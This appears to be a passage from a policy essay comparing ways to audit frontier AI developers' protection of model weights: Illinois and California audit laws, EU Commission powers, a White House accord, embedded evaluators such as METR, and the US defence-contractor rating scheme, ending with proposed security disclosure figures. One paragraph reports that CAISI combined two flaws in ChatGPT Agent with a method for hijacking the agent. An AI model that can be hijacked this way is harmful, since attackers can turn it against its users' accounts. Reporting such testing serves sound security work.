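Inspection also creates something new to steal, because an auditor's notes on a developer's weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, suppliers should be as secure as the developer, and the same should apply to auditors. The evaluator METR sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to known only to a small internal group (METR, 2026). That limits what one careless or disloyal employee can reveal, but a small non-profit would struggle to keep out a state attacker.

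### State audits in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state with a frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will then require every large developer to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with its duties. One of these is to follow its own published framework, which must cover how it protects unreleased weights against "internal or external parties".

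A foreign state is an external party, so state attackers are in scope if a firm promises in its framework to protect against them. SB 315 doesn't require firms to promise this, so an auditor can pass a firm with SL2 security if its framework is vague enough.

A developer can also write a separate document to comply with a law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic was the first developer to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". Anthropic wrote the framework for California's SB 53. If it did the same in Illinois, the auditor would check its compliance with the weaker document, and Anthropic could pass without meeting its main policy.

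SB 315 requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Someone who studies whether a model helps people make weapons would qualify as such an expert without knowing how to defend a network. The act doesn't require a security clearance. It bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and bars fees that depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and can choose a more lenient one the following year.

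The auditor may see every unredacted document that the job reasonably requires, but the developer can require the auditor to read the documents on site without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It sends the same redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, which may request access only to a redacted version. If an auditor finds a serious weakness in how the developer protects its model weights, the developer may therefore be able to withhold the details from Illinois officials as well as from potential attackers.

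California took a different approach and regulated the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which covers how outside organisations can assess models for compliance with state law. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with California law must be on a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

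AB 1405 is stricter than SB 315 about auditors' skills, because the audit team must have any specialised expertise its subject needs. A team auditing the protection of weights would therefore need people who understand network security, though they still wouldn't need security clearances. The audit report must also list anything within the audit's scope that the team didn't assess, and any material gaps in its access. That would help readers tell a thorough audit that found no problems from a shallow one, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the developer.

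### The European Commission and the White House accord

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it began requesting information about security practices late that month. Under the AI Act, it can ask for a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. A reply is still the company's own description, but the Commission can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, up to 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, with 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, the maximum fine would be about $138 million.

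If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity but doesn't mention state attackers, so the Commission would have to decide whether adequate protection must cover them. Its officials and experts have a duty of confidentiality, but the act doesn't require them to hold security clearances. The public will probably see little of the answers. An American developer may also hesitate to tell a foreign authority how it protects its weights, since the Commission's own network is an obvious target for spies.

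Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its part as independent assessments of its "safety controls". That term could mean protection for stored model weights or filters on dangerous answers, and a company can have one audited without the other. The accord also does not give the public an enforceable right to see an auditor's findings or require companies to use an auditor with a security clearance.

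### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer take in permanent outside evaluators who could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains.

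METR's earlier work suggests that this arrangement can produce useful verdicts without revealing secrets. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)). METR's updated review lists the private evidence it used, including five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a 2025 pilot, METR also judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. Readers could learn from a similar opinion on the August risk report whether the hidden caveats on six of its ten security controls conceal weaknesses.

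However, METR's main skill is evaluating models, and protection against states is not a stated focus of its work at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is right about a full audit, but the six have roughly an employee's access, so they could test how close an ordinary employee can get to the weights, if Anthropic allowed it.

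OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire less than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

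The first assessments at OpenAI cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of "security risks". That exception is tolerable in a study of how models behave, but in a security inspection it could let the developer withhold most of what the inspector came to examine.

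| Route | Are state attackers in scope? | Skills and clearance | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Only if the developer's framework promises protection against them | Expertise in model safety; no clearance | Developer in full; state and public with redactions |
| California AB 1405, register from 2029 | Depends on the audit | Expertise that fits the subject; no clearance | Developer |
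| European Commission requests, from August 2026 | If the developer names them or the Commission considers them part of "adequate" security | Officials and any experts they appoint; no clearance | Commission |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Only if the company counts theft among its safety controls | No enforceable requirement | No enforceable right for outsiders |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Not a stated focus | Model evaluation; no clearance announced | Public, with limited redactions |
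| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | No; alignment and safeguards | Model evaluation; no clearance announced | Public, after redactions |

None of these routes requires a security clearance, so an auditor may not know what intelligence agencies know about attackers' current methods. Auditors also lack an agreed standard for protecting model weights. The Institute for Progress wants defence and intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to set consensus guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

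Mathur reports that Amodei has since proposed going further. Under his proposal, developers would assess security risks before training a new frontier model, government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block training if the risk was unacceptable. Zvi supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would choose the auditors and decide what is good enough, and doubts that anyone could write a requirement that is hard for companies to game.

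### How the US rates defence contractors

The United States already grades companies on how well they protect secrets, without publishing the details. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees more than 10,000 contractor sites cleared for classified work. Each contractor inspects itself every year, and a senior manager certifies the result. DCSA's inspectors then study what the site does and who might want to steal from it. They also visit the site, interview employees, and examine records and computer systems.

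The inspectors classify each problem they find by how serious it is and whether it is isolated or systemic. They then decide whether the site generally conforms to the rules. If it does, they score it on how effectively it applies the rules, how well managers support security, how aware staff are of threats, and how it works with other organisations on security. Based on the score, they rate the site "satisfactory", "commendable" or "superior". A site that doesn't conform is rated "marginal" or "unsatisfactory", and can lose its clearance and therefore its classified contracts. DCSA doesn't routinely publish ratings, but contractors often announce the good ones.

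A similar grade for frontier developers would let customers and officials compare them without learning where any of them keeps its weights. DCSA couldn't just extend its own scheme to them, because that scheme covers classified information and a commercial model's weights are normally unclassified. An AI grade should also specify the asset being protected and the attacker, as RAND's scale does. DCSA's "Superior" rating means that a contractor handles the government's rules very well, not that it could resist an OC5 operation.

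The contractor scheme has other weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the agency, under its earlier name, had been unable to review about 60 per cent of cleared sites in 2016. Contractors normally know when inspectors are coming, so they can fix problems beforehand. The inspectors mainly check whether a site follows the rules and don't spend months trying to break in. Some of the criteria call for judgement, so two inspectors could rate the same site differently. Each rating covers only one site, so an attacker could still steal everything from a company with five good sites by getting in through a sixth.

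### A minimum disclosure

A single grade would also hide why a developer got it. Four kinds of figures would narrow the uncertainty about the gaps without publishing a plan of the defences, especially if an inspector with full access signed them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress generally favour public disclosure about automated AI research but accept that some details may be fit only for the government. The same division would work here, with the figures going to the public and the evidence to a government body with cleared staff.

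| Figure | Gap it informs | How a developer could game it | What it would give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-years by function | Resource gap | Relabel reliability or alignment staff; count beginners as equal to experts | Functions with very few people |
| Share of sensitive assets at each security level | Level gap; over several years, the time gap | Define "sensitive" narrowly; pad the list with old models | That some assets have weak protection, but not which |
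| Test results as attacker effort | Level gap | Hire weak testers, limit their scope, or publish only good results | How cheap an attack might be |
| Time to detection | Level gap | Use noisy tests; leave out thefts that nobody noticed | How long a thief probably has |

Developers should report staff-years for each function, such as network defence, insider threats, physical security and testing, and list contractors separately. Staff-years alone would still leave the size of the resource gap uncertain. If Anthropic reported 400 staff-years, and each cost between $0.5 million and $1.5 million as assumed earlier, its payroll would be between $200 million and $600 million. That range is $400 million wide, compared with about $660 million now. A rounded payroll figure would narrow it more. Developers should also report how much computing their security agents use.

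For weights, the share of assets at each level has to count each model at the level of its weakest copy. Suppose a developer has ten sensitive models and keeps four copies of each, with 36 copies at SL4 and four at SL2. It could report that 90 per cent of its copies are at SL4. But if the four weak copies belong to four different models, a thief can get those models at SL2, and only 60 per cent of the models are at SL4. Algorithmic secrets need a separate count, perhaps by research project, because nobody can list every copy of an idea in people's heads.

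Test results need the most explanation. A report should give the number of testers, how long they worked, their budget, the AI models they used, and whether they started with an employee's login, so that readers can compare the test with RAND's attacker classes. Four testers working for six weeks put in 24 person-weeks, compared with about 170 for an OC3 team of ten people working for four months and 5,200 for an OC4 team of 100 people working for a year. If the four testers fail, the developer has shown that it can resist about half a per cent of the labour in an OC4 operation. If they succeed, the developer is clearly not at SL4. A test on the full scale of OC4 would cost $52 million, assuming $10,000 per person-week.

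Stopping a test too early can also produce a wrong result. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). After more work, CAISI combined them with a method for hijacking the agent in an attack that succeeded about half the time. That test covered a product and its users' accounts rather than the theft of weights, but inspectors of weight stores could make the same mistake. To prevent selective reporting, an auditor should choose the testers and register each test before it starts. The developer could publish the result after repairing the flaws.

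Staff have to detect a theft before the thief finishes copying the weights. Suppose testers stage ten decoy thefts. Staff notice six of them, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 days, and never notice the other four. A developer could report an average of four days by leaving out the failures. It should report how many thefts staff noticed within a day, a week and a month, and how many they missed. Publishing these figures a year late would make them less useful to a thief who wants to know how much time he has.

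The four figures are least useful for estimating the time gap. If the share of models at SL4 rose from 20 to 40 per cent in a year, the rest would take three more years at the same pace. But the last models may well be the ones that researchers use most and that are hardest to lock away. A developer could also report when it expects its slowest projects to finish, without giving locations or suppliers. Cedar, for instance, would report that it expects its secure chips to arrive in January 2030.
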